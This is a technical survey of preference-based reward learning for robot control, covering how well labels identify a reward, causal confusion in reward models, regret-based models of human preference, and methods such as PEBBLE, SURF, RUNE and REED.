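| Always picks the larger sum | Segments of every length | At least the scale of the reward and the rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps rewards in order and zeros at zero |
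| Always picks the larger sum | Whole trajectories from a starting state | At least shaping, scale and the rewards of unreachable transitions |

The first row assumes more informative comparisons than any used in practice, because it allows a teacher to compare a single step with an empty segment. Such comparisons determine both the constant and the potential. Researchers normally compare segments of the same length, and Skalse and colleagues leave open how limits on segment length would affect their results.

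Leaving the rewards of impossible transitions undetermined is harmless until the dynamics change, for instance when engineers move a policy from a simulator to a physical robot. If the reward depends on the next state, a transition that was impossible in the simulator may then occur, with a reward that no label constrained.

The table also shows that a perfect teacher can leave more undetermined than one who makes mistakes. Perfect answers give only the order of two sums, but a fallible teacher's error rate depends on the gap between them and so also indicates its size. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a gamble. A safe action earns 0, and a risky action wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. A perfect teacher ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10, so no number of perfect labels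 on single outcomes can determine whether the agent should take it.

A Bradley–Terry teacher would eventually reveal the answer, but it chooses safety over winning only about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,000 when the prize is 9. A question that labels can settle in theory may therefore still require far too many labels to collect.

The problem can also arise without chance events. In a similar example, an agent can leave a room in one step with a reward of −2, or by a two-step detour whose steps have equal rewards. If the teacher compares single steps, a perfect answer shows only that the direct step is worse than a detour step. This is true whether each detour step has a reward of −0.5, which makes the detour the better route, or −1.5, which makes it the worse one. Comparing two-step segments would resolve this case, but Knox and colleagues show how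 to construct a similar example for any fixed segment length. Longer tasks with varied behaviour usually offer many different mixtures of reward to compare, which narrows down the possible reward sizes, so the Oracle teacher's answers on the Walker leave less undetermined than the answers in these examples.

### Accurate on labels, wrong about behaviour

A reward model can also predict new labels well and still train a bad policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using far more labels than most studies do. On each of three simulated tasks, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced its actions with random ones at six rates, from none to all. This produced 324 trajectories of widely varying quality. A program compared every pair using the true reward, which gave 52,326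 labels. They trained a neural network on these labels to predict reward, then trained a new agent on the learned reward for a million steps.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: touch a target with a two-jointed arm | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding: bring food to a patient's mouth | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching: scratch a spot on a patient's arm | 93% | 1% | 97% |

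On all three tasks, the learned reward function gave a higher total to the bad policy than to the policy trained on the true reward (45 versus 3.4 on Reacher), so reinforcement learning did not cause the failure.

The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. In the recorded trajectories, joint speed was weakly correlated with reward, and the network gave it a small positive weight. Reinforcement learning then pushed the speed far beyond anything in the data. In the Feeding trajectories, the spoon nearly always approached the patient from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the agent carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. Tien and colleagues call such errors causal confusion, meaning that the reward model relies on features that accompany good behaviour but are not the reason for the preference.

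Choosing better inputs sometimes helped. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds from the Reacher network's inputs, performance improved sharply. The same treatment did not help in Feeding, because the network was misusing the spoon's offset from the mouth, an input the true reward depends on. When the network lacked a relevant input and could not observe the food, the robot held the spoon near the mouth and spilled its contents, and success fell from 97% to 4%. An agent with the same limited view but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

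More labels helped much more in Feeding than in Reacher. With 780, 7,140 and 52,326 labels, success was 6%, 44% and 60% in Feeding, but 4%, 5% and 10% in Reacher. The 52,326 labels contain less information than their number suggests, because they compare only 324 trajectories. Even perfect labels can determine only the order of those trajectories, which takes at most about 2,240 bits to specify. Extra labels on similar recordings would also never have shown the teacher an arm spinning at full speed.

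In the usual training loop, the agent's latest behaviour goes into the buffer, so a teacher would soon see the spinning arm and could rate it lower. Tien and colleagues collected all their labels beforehand and did only preliminary work on repeated labelling. Their results therefore show how badly a fixed set of labels can mislead, but are weaker evidence about labels collected during training. The danger also depends on the task. For a two-legged runner rewarded essentially for forward speed, which the network could observe directly, the learned reward was seriously wrong only with the smallest set of labels.

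Across the results, accuracy on held-out labels was a poor predictor of policy quality. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%. Held-out pairs come from the same recordings as the training pairs, so validation accuracy cannot reveal errors about behaviour that appears in neither set.

### Asking for a reason

If a preference has several possible explanations, the teacher can name the right one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". A neural network turns each trajectory into a vector, and a language model does the same for the sentence. The method splits the trajectory's vector into a part along the sentence's vector and a remainder. It trains the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, using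 only the reward from the first part. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference between the two trajectories' rewards from the remainder.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on a robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the training data for picking up a cube and always blue in the data for placing one. They then swapped the colours. A standard reward model trained on picking alone predicted 98% of preferences correctly before the swap and 54% after it. A standard model trained on both tasks reached 60% after the swap, even though its training data contained evidence that colour didn't matter. With reasons and the stricter penalty, accuracy was 82%. Another method that received the same reasons but did not separate out the remainder reached 62%, so the gain came from how the model used the reasons as well as from having them.

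With camera images instead of object positions as input, the standard single-task model fell to 17% after the swap, well below chance, because its predictions followed the colour. The version with reasons scored 71% after training on two tasks and 96% after training on four. In the four-task test without images, however, it did slightly worse than the standard multi-task model at pulling.

Adding labels helped much more when they came with reasons. Doubling the labels from 1,000 to 2,000 per task raised the accuracy for picking from 82% to 91%, whereas the methods without the split barely improved. With reasons for a quarter of the labels, accuracy reached 78%. But all of these reasons came from a program that knew the true reward, and people may give vague or mistaken ones. A sentence also takes longer to give than a choice and can carry many more bits, so methods that use the same number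 of labels may require different amounts of effort from the teacher.

### What people compare

Everything so far assumes that a teacher adds up the rewards within each segment. Knox and colleagues dispute this. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both sums are −2, so the summed-reward account predicts that the teacher is equally likely to choose either segment. Most people would surely prefer the one in which the robot gets closer to the goal.

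The alternative is to judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far its actions depart from the best available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected return of an optimal policy from state $s$, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ there and acting optimally afterwards. Then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

and the Bradley–Terry model applies to negative regret in place of summed reward. If the dynamics involve no chance, the formula simplifies to

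$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big),$$

where $s_0$ and $s_k$ are the first and last states. The robot that approaches the goal has zero regret. The robot that moves away has a regret of 4, two for the wasted steps and two for the steps needed to undo them. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the approaching robot is 98%.

On this account, the dynamics affect the label itself. If someone opened a shortcut behind the robot that is moving away, its actions might become optimal, and its regret would then fall to zero, although the rewards in the clip would not change. The account also removes several ambiguities. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited labels based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, even if the teacher is perfect and episodes can end early. In the gamble, a teacher who judges by regret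 prefers the risky action when the prize is 11 and the safe one when it is 9, regardless of the outcome.

### Evidence from human subjects

Knox and colleagues tested which account fits people better by recruiting workers online and teaching them a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move had a small cost. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After discarding data from people who seemed inattentive or had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

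Random guessing gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 on such data, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward account and 0.57 for the regret account. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54% and 57% for a person's actual answer, so regret fits better but neither account predicts individual answers well. In a more direct test, which used pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people's choices still correlated with how much each route had improved the vehicle's position.

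The choice of account also affected label efficiency. With about 18 to 90 human labels, rewards fitted under the regret account led to near-optimal policies more often than those fitted under the summed-reward account. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal policies. The comparison favored summed reward in one respect, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs to help it. Without that batch, policies based on summed reward did worse than random movement.

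These subjects had learned the true rewards and practised the game, so they could tell good routes from bad ones, but a person watching an unfamiliar robot may not know what optimal behaviour looks like. Other accounts assume that the teacher knows less. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as adding the rewards in a segment to their own estimate of the value of its last state. *SP3O* (2026) assumes that the teacher understands where the policy under evaluation is heading, but not that they know the optimal policy.

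### When the algorithm assumes the wrong account

Suppose people judge by regret but the algorithm fits summed reward, as nearly all algorithms do. Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that the network then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. This is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. If the dynamics are deterministic, it equals the true reward after shaping with the potential $V^*$.

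An exact advantage function, used as a reward, has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the agent learns faster because each step's reward already reflects the long-run consequences. In simulated grid worlds, agents learned faster even from an approximate advantage function than from the true reward. This may be why methods based on summed reward work well with human labels even though summed reward describes human preferences poorly.

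Labels on equal-length segments again leave the constant undetermined, so the best action may not score exactly 0, as it should. If the learned values are slightly too high, the agent may find a loop with a positive total and repeat it forever instead of finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest value. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better. Padding finished episodes with zero-reward steps brought the best action's score closer to 0 but did not remove the bias.

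An advantage function also depends on the environment's dynamics. If those dynamics change, the best actions may change too, and a function that scores actions by their old consequences will mislead the agent. A true reward function would still be valid. Experiments with B-Pref's simulated teachers cannot reveal any of these problems, because those teachers compute their answers from summed reward, as the algorithms assume.

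### The case for the simpler account

Summed reward is much easier to fit because the algorithm only adds up the network's outputs and compares the totals. Under the regret account, the loss depends on $V^*$ and $Q^*$, which generally change when the reward function does, even if the optimal policy stays the same. The algorithm would therefore have to solve the control problem again at each update. Knox and colleagues avoided this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features by estimating the values from a set of policies prepared in advance. Extending this method to large neural networks is difficult.

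Another option is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used the same delivery game and tried to steer people towards one account or the other. Displaying each route's summed reward or regret moved people's answers towards whichever number they saw. Teaching people, in groups of ten, to calculate one of the two also moved their answers towards the one they were taught. Changing the question to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards summed reward.

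Training people to judge by summed reward carried over to a new game with different rewards, but training them to judge by regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Even so, untrained people in the new game followed the regret account more closely than trained people followed summed reward. Closer agreement with an account also did not guarantee a better reward model. In the original game, people trained to judge by summed reward did so more consistently than untrained people, yet rewards fitted to their answers produced near-optimal policies less often. The researchers attribute this to ambiguities in summed reward, which remain even when people follow it faithfully.

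## Saving labels without a model of the environment

An algorithm can waste labels no matter how it models human judgement. It may have the teacher compare two clips of a robot twitching on the floor, or keep training the policy on old rewards that newer labels have corrected. PEBBLE (2021), which recomputes the rewards of stored experience, addresses both problems, and many later methods for saving labels build on it.

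### How PEBBLE works

PEBBLE adds a phase of exploration to the usual training loop and changes how the policy learns.

1. For the first 10,000 steps, or ten episodes of the Walker, the agent explores without any labels. Its reward is $r^{\text{int}}_t = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$, where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the state $s_t$ among all stored states. A state at distance 2 from that neighbour earns 0.69, and a state at distance 0.1 earns −2.3. The average of these logarithms rises with the entropy of the visited states, so the agent learns to spread its visits widely.
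2. The teacher compares a batch of segment pairs, and the algorithm fits three reward networks to all the labels collected so far.
3. The algorithm recomputes the reward of every stored transition with the updated networks.
4. The agent acts for another 20,000 steps, and Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy algorithm, trains on transitions drawn from the whole buffer. It fits a Q-function, a network that estimates the return that follows an action in a given state, and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the labels run out.

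Exploration saves labels at the start of training. An untrained Walker barely moves, so its segments look alike and comparing them reveals little. Off-policy learning mainly saves environment steps, since each stored transition can train the networks many times. It saves labels only indirectly, because a policy that improves sooner gives the teacher better behaviour to compare before the labels run out.

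Relabelling stored transitions with the current reward model makes them safe to reuse. Suppose an early reward model assigned 0.8 to the steps in which the Walker lunges forward and falls, and training on later labels lowered that to −0.3. Without relabelling, the agent would keep learning from 0.8 as long as those transitions stayed in the buffer. Updating the stored rewards takes computing time but no additional labels.

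### What PEBBLE achieved

Lee and colleagues first tested PEBBLE with a simulated teacher that followed the true reward. On the Walker, the Cheetah and the Quadruped, 1,400 labels were enough to match Soft Actor-Critic trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. Even with up to 2,100 labels, this version fell short of PPO trained on the true reward.

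PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six Meta-World tasks, but with far larger label budgets. The budget was up to 10,000 labels for four of the tasks and up to 50,000 for the other two, opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a target. At three to five seconds per comparison, a person would need between 42 and 69 hours to give 50,000 labels.

PEBBLE and the PPO method differ in their exploration, learning algorithm and choice of questions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one difference. In a separate test on the Quadruped, with 1,400 labels throughout, PEBBLE's relabelling improved the return considerably, and exploration improved it further. Because the number of labels was fixed, this test does not measure how many labels either part saves. Exploration also helped the PPO version on the Quadruped and the Walker, so its benefit does not depend on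 off-policy learning.

Lee and colleagues then provided the labels themselves, comparing one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour. It took 50 labels to teach a simulated cart to swing a pole, 200 to teach the Quadruped to wave a front leg, and 50 to teach a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. The 2017 backflip took 900 labels, but the comparison is loose because neither experiment scored the result. The clearest reason to use human labels came from the Walker. An agent trained on the benchmark's own reward reached the maximum score by walking on one leg, and 200 human labels taught it to use both.

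### Asking where reward models disagree

PEBBLE's three reward networks start from different random weights and learn from the same labels. Their predictions tend to be similar for behaviour that resembles the labelled segments and to differ elsewhere. Disagreement sampling, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, picks the candidate pairs on which the networks' predictions vary most.

Suppose the three networks predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that the first segment in pair A will be preferred, and all predict 50% for pair B. The average is 50% for both pairs, so a rule based on the uncertainty of the average prediction ranks them equally. But pair B may consist of two identical segments, in which case a label would add no information. Disagreement sampling selects pair A, where any answer contradicts at least one network's prediction.

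The benefit varies by task, as it did in 2017. Lee and colleagues found that disagreement sampling and the simpler uncertainty rule both outperformed random sampling on the Quadruped, but neither did on the Walker or the Cheetah. In Meta-World, choosing uncertain pairs generally helped on the harder tasks but made little difference on closing a drawer or opening a window. On an easy task, random pairs may already cover the behaviour that matters. The networks can also make the same mistake, in which case their predictions agree on pairs that would be valuable to label.

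A question may improve the reward model without improving the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is a common reason for wasted labels. Suppose the Walker can already walk, but its buffer still holds thousands of early falls. If the networks disagree most about the falls, the algorithm uses its labels to rank them, while the agent needs labels that show which of two gaits is better.

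Hu and colleagues collect preference labels on behaviour from the current policy and give recent experience extra weight when training the Q-function, so that the new labels affect the states the agent now visits. They report substantial savings in both labels and environment steps. However, the learned reward for unfamiliar behaviour goes unchecked until the policy produces that behaviour.

### SURF: labels from the reward model itself

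*SURF* (2022) extends PEBBLE by training on pairs that the teacher never saw. For each unlabelled pair, the current reward model predicts the answer. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the algorithm treats the prediction as a label, called a pseudo-label, and adds it to the training data:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{teacher}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{pseudo}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the pseudo-labels. With a threshold of 0.99, one segment must lead by at least $\ln 99 = 4.6$ in summed reward.

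Pseudo-labels can help the network apply what it has learned more consistently across the buffer, although they contain no new information from the teacher. They can also reinforce confident mistakes. A high confidence threshold excludes doubtful predictions, but the reward models of Tien and colleagues were over 90% accurate on new pairs and still rewarded the wrong behaviour.

SURF also gets more training examples from each real label by cropping. It cuts both segments of a labelled pair to the same slightly shorter length, with a random starting point in each, and keeps the teacher's answer. Cropping assumes that no single moment at the edge of a segment decided the preference. If a teacher prefers "reach, grip, lift" because of the lift, the label no longer fits once a crop removes the lift.

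### RUNE: exploring where the reward is uncertain

Disagreement sampling can choose only among segments that the agent has already recorded. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced RUNE, which sends the agent to collect segments that the reward networks disagree about. The agent trains on

$$r_t = \bar r(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\, \sigma_r(s_t,a_t),$$

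where $\bar r$ is the average of the networks' rewards, $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation, and $\beta_t$ shrinks as training proceeds. If three networks assign 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to a step, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.24. Another step to which all three assign 0.5 gets no bonus.

PEBBLE's first phase rewards all unfamiliar states equally, including those irrelevant to the task. RUNE's bonus instead depends on the labels, and it continues after the first questions. But the bonus vanishes wherever the networks share an error, so it misses the same errors as disagreement sampling. A large bonus can also draw the agent away from good behaviour it has already learned, so $\beta_t$ has to fall.

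### Meta-Reward-Net: judging a reward by the values it produces

The usual loss trains the reward model so that the total rewards of two segments predict which one the labeler preferred. In 2022, Liu, Bai and colleagues proposed Meta-Reward-Net, which also trains the reward model so that a Q-function learned from its rewards agrees with the labels.

The calculation has an inner and an outer step. In the inner step, the Q-function, with weights $\theta$, learns from the current reward model, with weights $\psi$:

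$$\theta'(\psi) = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \sum \big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \hat r_\psi(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. The updated weights $\theta'$ depend on $\psi$, since different rewards would have led to a different update. In the outer step, the algorithm puts the sum of $Q_{\theta'}$ over each segment into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the summed reward, and computes the loss on the teacher's labels. It then changes $\psi$ to reduce that loss, using the chain rule:

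$$\frac{dL}{d\psi} = \frac{dL}{d\theta'}\,\frac{d\theta'}{d\psi}.$$

If the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ but the updated Q-function assigns higher values to $\sigma^0$, the outer step raises the rewards that would have increased the values in $\sigma^1$. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this method outperformed earlier ones when labels were scarce.

The outer step differs slightly from what simulated teachers do, because a Q-value includes rewards that come after the segment ends, while a simulated teacher counts only those inside it. A robot standing idle beside its goal may therefore have high Q-values and still lose the comparison. Q-values also depend on where actions lead, so Meta-Reward-Net passes some information about the dynamics to the reward model, although it never predicts a next state. Metcalf and colleagues later compared next-state prediction with all three extensions.

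### Labels from vision-language models

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly replaced the teacher with a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) combines such a model with a smaller number of human labels. Its method, PrefVLM, converts the task description and each camera image into vectors and scores each image by the similarity between the two. It then labels the segment with the higher total score as preferred.

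These scores are noisy. On a recording of an expert opening a door, the score followed the actual progress only roughly. PrefVLM therefore compares each machine label with the prediction of the reward model it is training, using a filter adapted from RIME. The test quantity is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the machine's answer. With thresholds of 0.5 and 3, for example, the algorithm would

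- accept the label if $P$ is above 61%,
- reverse it if $P$ is below 5%, and
- treat the pair as uncertain otherwise, and send a random sample of such pairs to a person.

PrefVLM also uses the human answers to adapt the vision-language model to the robot. A second training task, in which the model predicts the action that led from one image to the next, helps with this adaptation. PrefVLM thus uses information about the dynamics in the labeller but not in the reward model.

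On five Meta-World tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report matching or exceeding the success rates of earlier methods with up to half the human labels. The filter can introduce errors of its own because it treats agreement between two networks as evidence that a label is correct. If both networks respond to the same misleading cue, the filter never sends the pair to a person. If the reward model is confidently wrong, the filter reverses a correct label.

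### Ranking several images at once

A vision-language model can rank several images in one request, which would tire a person. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to such rankings. It treats a ranking of $K$ segments as a series of choices, each picking the best of those that remain:

$$P(\sigma^{(1)} \succ \dots \succ \sigma^{(K)}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp \hat r(\sigma^{(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp \hat r(\sigma^{(j)})},$$

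where $\hat r(\sigma)$ is a segment's summed reward. A ranking of four items has 24 possible orders and can carry up to 4.6 bits, compared with one bit for a single comparison.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested whether this extra information helps in practice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked images from three Meta-World tasks, four groups at a time, in 728 requests per run. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

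| Source of the reward | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of four images, Plackett–Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of four images, split into six pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| One pair of images per request | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Rankings of four brought no clear gain over single pairs, even though each ranking implies six comparisons. The results varied widely between runs, with standard errors of around 20 percentage points on Door Close, so five runs may be too few to detect a moderate benefit. Katkuri and colleagues also compared the Plackett–Luce loss with splitting the same rankings into pairs, and found no significant difference on any task after correcting for multiple comparisons.

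On two of the three tasks, every kind of machine label fell far short of the true reward. Label quality depended heavily on what was visible to the model. Katkuri and colleagues tried various camera positions and made the robot transparent so it would not block the view, but the models they tested still performed poorly on grasping. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, produced no successful policy in preliminary tests.

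### Preferences from other tasks

PrefO2O (Wang et al., 2026) replaces labels on a new task with human labels from related tasks. It trains a network to turn each segment into a vector, and represents each pair of segments by the difference between their vectors. A second network compresses these differences into a form that looks similar across tasks but still predicts the teacher's answer.

On the new task, an algorithm called optimal transport matches each unlabelled pair of segments to labelled pairs that relate to the rest of their own set in a similar way. A weighted vote over these matches sets the label. If 70% of the vote favours the first segment, the new pair gets that label with a confidence of 0.7. This confidence is multiplied by a second factor, which falls as the pair looks less like the old data and is 0.37 for a pair that is as hard to reconstruct as the average old one.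 The label of such a pair has a weight of 0.7 × 0.37, or about 0.26, in the Bradley–Terry loss. PEBBLE trains the policy.

PrefO2O used 100 human labels on each earlier task, typically two or three tasks, and none on the new one. It matched or outperformed agents whose labels came from the new task's true reward. However, PrefO2O also started with a pretrained reward model while the other agents started from scratch, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the transferred labels. When the earlier tasks used a different robot, success fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a physical arm, policies trained in simulation stacked a cube in 7 of 10 trials and placed an object in a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for an older transfer method.

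Transfer saves human effort only if the old labels already exist or can serve several new tasks. It also depends on people wanting similar things in each task. If the earlier labels favor fast, direct movement and the new task involves handling eggs, a large majority of the votes may go to the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about qualities absent from all the earlier tasks remain an open problem.

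### Rewards from elapsed time

Some robot reward models learn without preferences. They use recordings of successful tasks and label each frame based on how much of the task remains. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the time left in seconds. If a robot takes 10 seconds to put a cup on a shelf, the frame at 4 seconds gets the label 6. The paper trains a vision-language model on more than 7,000 hours of such recordings, covering robots, simulations and people.

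The negative of the predicted time left can serve as the potential in potential-based shaping. With $\gamma = 1$, a step that reduces the estimate from 6 seconds to 5.5 earns 0.5. If this term supplements a correct reward for success, errors in the estimate may slow learning but do not change the best policy. If it is the only reward, the agent learns to reach states where the estimate is low, even if the task is not complete.

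Huang and colleagues tested how well RynnValue ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts on unfamiliar robots. Their measure, Kendall's $\tau_a$, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. RynnValue scored 0.704. The best earlier model, trained on both preferences and progress, scored 0.655, but only 0.292 when trained without the preferences. In reinforcement learning on physical robots, the success rate was 72.5% with RynnValue and 52.5% with the strongest alternative.

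These results depend on preventing the model from counting frames. During training, Huang and colleagues sampled frames at irregular intervals and often shuffled their order. The score fell to 0.207 with regular intervals and to 0.159 without shuffling.

Time is also an imperfect measure of progress. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that careful alignment can take a long time with little visible change, while a single movement can complete a major part of the task. Labels based on time also ignore how the task is done. Two attempts that finish equally fast get the same label even if one scrapes the table, and time to completion doesn't favor a Walker that uses both legs. People still do much of the work, since they have to record the demonstrations.

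*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models, including RynnValue, on 1,117 videos of real robots that sometimes lost progress. None reliably detected the losses. The smaller version of RynnValue caught about half of them, but only 15% of the losses it reported were real. When elapsed time and progress diverged, nearly two thirds of the models followed time more closely than progress on most videos. The models detected dropped objects more easily than misplaced ones, which look like progress unless the model checks them against the instruction. No model could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment.

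The best models were much better at comparing whole attempts. Among attempts at the same task, they gave the highest final score to the most complete one at least three quarters of the time. Liang and colleagues conclude that how accurate a reward model needs to be depends on how it is used. A model used to choose between finished attempts only has to rank them correctly, whereas a policy trained on step-by-step rewards will tend towards whatever behaviour the model overrates. Current models are therefore better suited to supplying preference labels for whole attempts than to replacing the reward at every step.

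## Training the reward model to predict the next state

An ordinary reward model learns only from labelled segments. On the Walker, 50 labels cover at most 5,000 steps, because each label compares two 50-step segments. The agent takes 500,000 steps in the same run, so at least 99% of its experience is never used to train the reward model. A dynamics-aware reward model also learns from that unlabelled experience.

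The model has two parts. An encoder $\phi$ turns a state and an action into a representation, which is a vector of numbers, and a small function $w$ turns the representation into a reward:

$$\hat r(s,a) = w\big(\phi(s,a)\big).$$

A second training task for the encoder makes the model dynamics-aware. A predictor $g$ takes $\phi(s_t,a_t)$ as input and predicts a representation of the next state, $s_{t+1}$. The labels train $\phi$ and $w$, while unlabelled transitions train $\phi$ and $g$. Computing a reward requires only $\phi$ and $w$.

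A reward function that takes the next state as an extra input, $r(s,a,s')$, can score an action by its result, but unlike a model trained to predict the next state, it learns only from labels. A dynamics-aware reward model also differs from a world model used for planning, which simulates the results of many possible actions so that the agent can pick the best. The predictor $g$ is not used to choose actions, so its errors matter only through their effect on the encoder.

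Researchers often add next-state prediction to a value function instead of a reward model. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) did this and found the added prediction crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. A value function changes when the policy changes, whereas a reward model scores only the current step. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) compares reward prediction to learning a value function with a discount $\gamma$ of 0.

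### The REED network

*Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) introduced a dynamics-aware reward model called REED, which Metcalf and colleagues tested more widely in a later paper. REED's prediction task comes from self-predictive representations, a method that helps agents learn from less experience. The network predicts its own representation of the next state rather than the state itself.

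Suppose the Walker leans forward and pushes off with one leg. The table follows this transition through the network.

| Step | Calculation | Size of the result for the Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the state | $z^s_t = f_s(s_t)$ | 20 numbers |
| Encode the action | $z^a_t = f_a(a_t)$ | 10 |
| Combine the two | $z^{sa}_t = f_{sa}(z^s_t, z^a_t)$ | 256 |
| Predict the next state's representation | $\hat z^s_{t+1} = g_d(z^{sa}_t)$ | 20 |
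| Compress the prediction | $\hat y = h_{\text{pro}}(\hat z^s_{t+1})$ | 5 |
| Adjust it (distillation version only) | $\hat y \leftarrow h_{\text{pre}}(\hat y)$ | 5 |
| Encode and compress the real next state | $y = h_{\text{pro}}(f_s(s_{t+1}))$ | 5 |
| Compute the reward | $\hat r = \tanh(w \cdot z^{sa}_t + b)$ | 1 |

Training brings the prediction $\hat y$ closer to the target $y$. If the push tips the Walker further forward, the combined representation $z^{sa}_t$ has to contain enough information to predict that tilt. The final layer computes the reward from the 256 numbers in this same representation.

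Earlier reward networks combined the state and the action at the input. REED encodes them separately because the prediction target must describe the next state alone. If the target also included the next action, it would depend on the policy, and so would the reward function. A value function depends on the policy anyway, and the network in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* predicts a representation of the next state and action together.

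The predictor $g_d$ is a single linear layer, so it performs well only if the next state is nearly a linear function of the encoder's representation. A more powerful predictor could predict the next state even from a poor representation. By contrast, *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) inserts an adapter between the shared representation and the prediction, so that the prediction task constrains the representation less.

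### Two ways to score a prediction

The distillation version of REED uses negative cosine similarity:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = -\cos\big(\hat y,\ \text{sg}(y)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if $\hat y = (3, 4)$ and $y = (4, 3)$, the cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$, so the loss is −0.96. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that the update treats $y$ as a fixed vector. Training therefore moves the prediction towards the target and ignores any improvement that would come from moving the target. The state encoder still learns, because the prediction depends on its output for $s_t$.

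The contrastive version instead rewards the network for matching each prediction to the right next state:

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\hat y, \text{sg}(y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k} \exp\big(\cos(y, \hat y_k)/\tau\big)}.$$

The sum covers predictions $\hat y_k$ for other states in the same training batch. Metcalf and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.005, which magnifies small differences in cosine. If the right match has a cosine of 0.96 and the only other prediction has 0.95, the loss is $-0.01/0.005 = -2$, but it rises to +2 if the other prediction has 0.97.

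### The order of training

REED adds two steps to PEBBLE just before each round of questions. It trains the encoders and the next-state predictor on transitions from the whole buffer, then copies the encoder weights into the reward model. The rest of PEBBLE stays the same, including the use of disagreement sampling to choose the questions.

Training on next-state prediction comes before the preference queries so that the newest transitions can influence which pairs the teacher compares. Each of the three reward networks has its own next-state predictor.

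The labels then train the encoders and the final layer, but not the next-state predictor or the compression layers. For the Walker, the layer sizes imply about 140,000 weights in the encoders and 257 in the final layer. REED therefore does not freeze its representation, so training on labels can still separate two actions that next-state prediction has made look alike.

### Why a constant representation also minimises the loss

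The distillation loss can be minimized by a representation that contains no information about the state. If the encoder gives every state the same vector and the predictor always outputs that vector, the cosine is 1 and the loss is −1, its lowest possible value. *SJEPA* (2026) proves a similar result for squared error and adds that penalizing complicated dynamics makes the problem worse, because dynamics are simplest when nothing changes.

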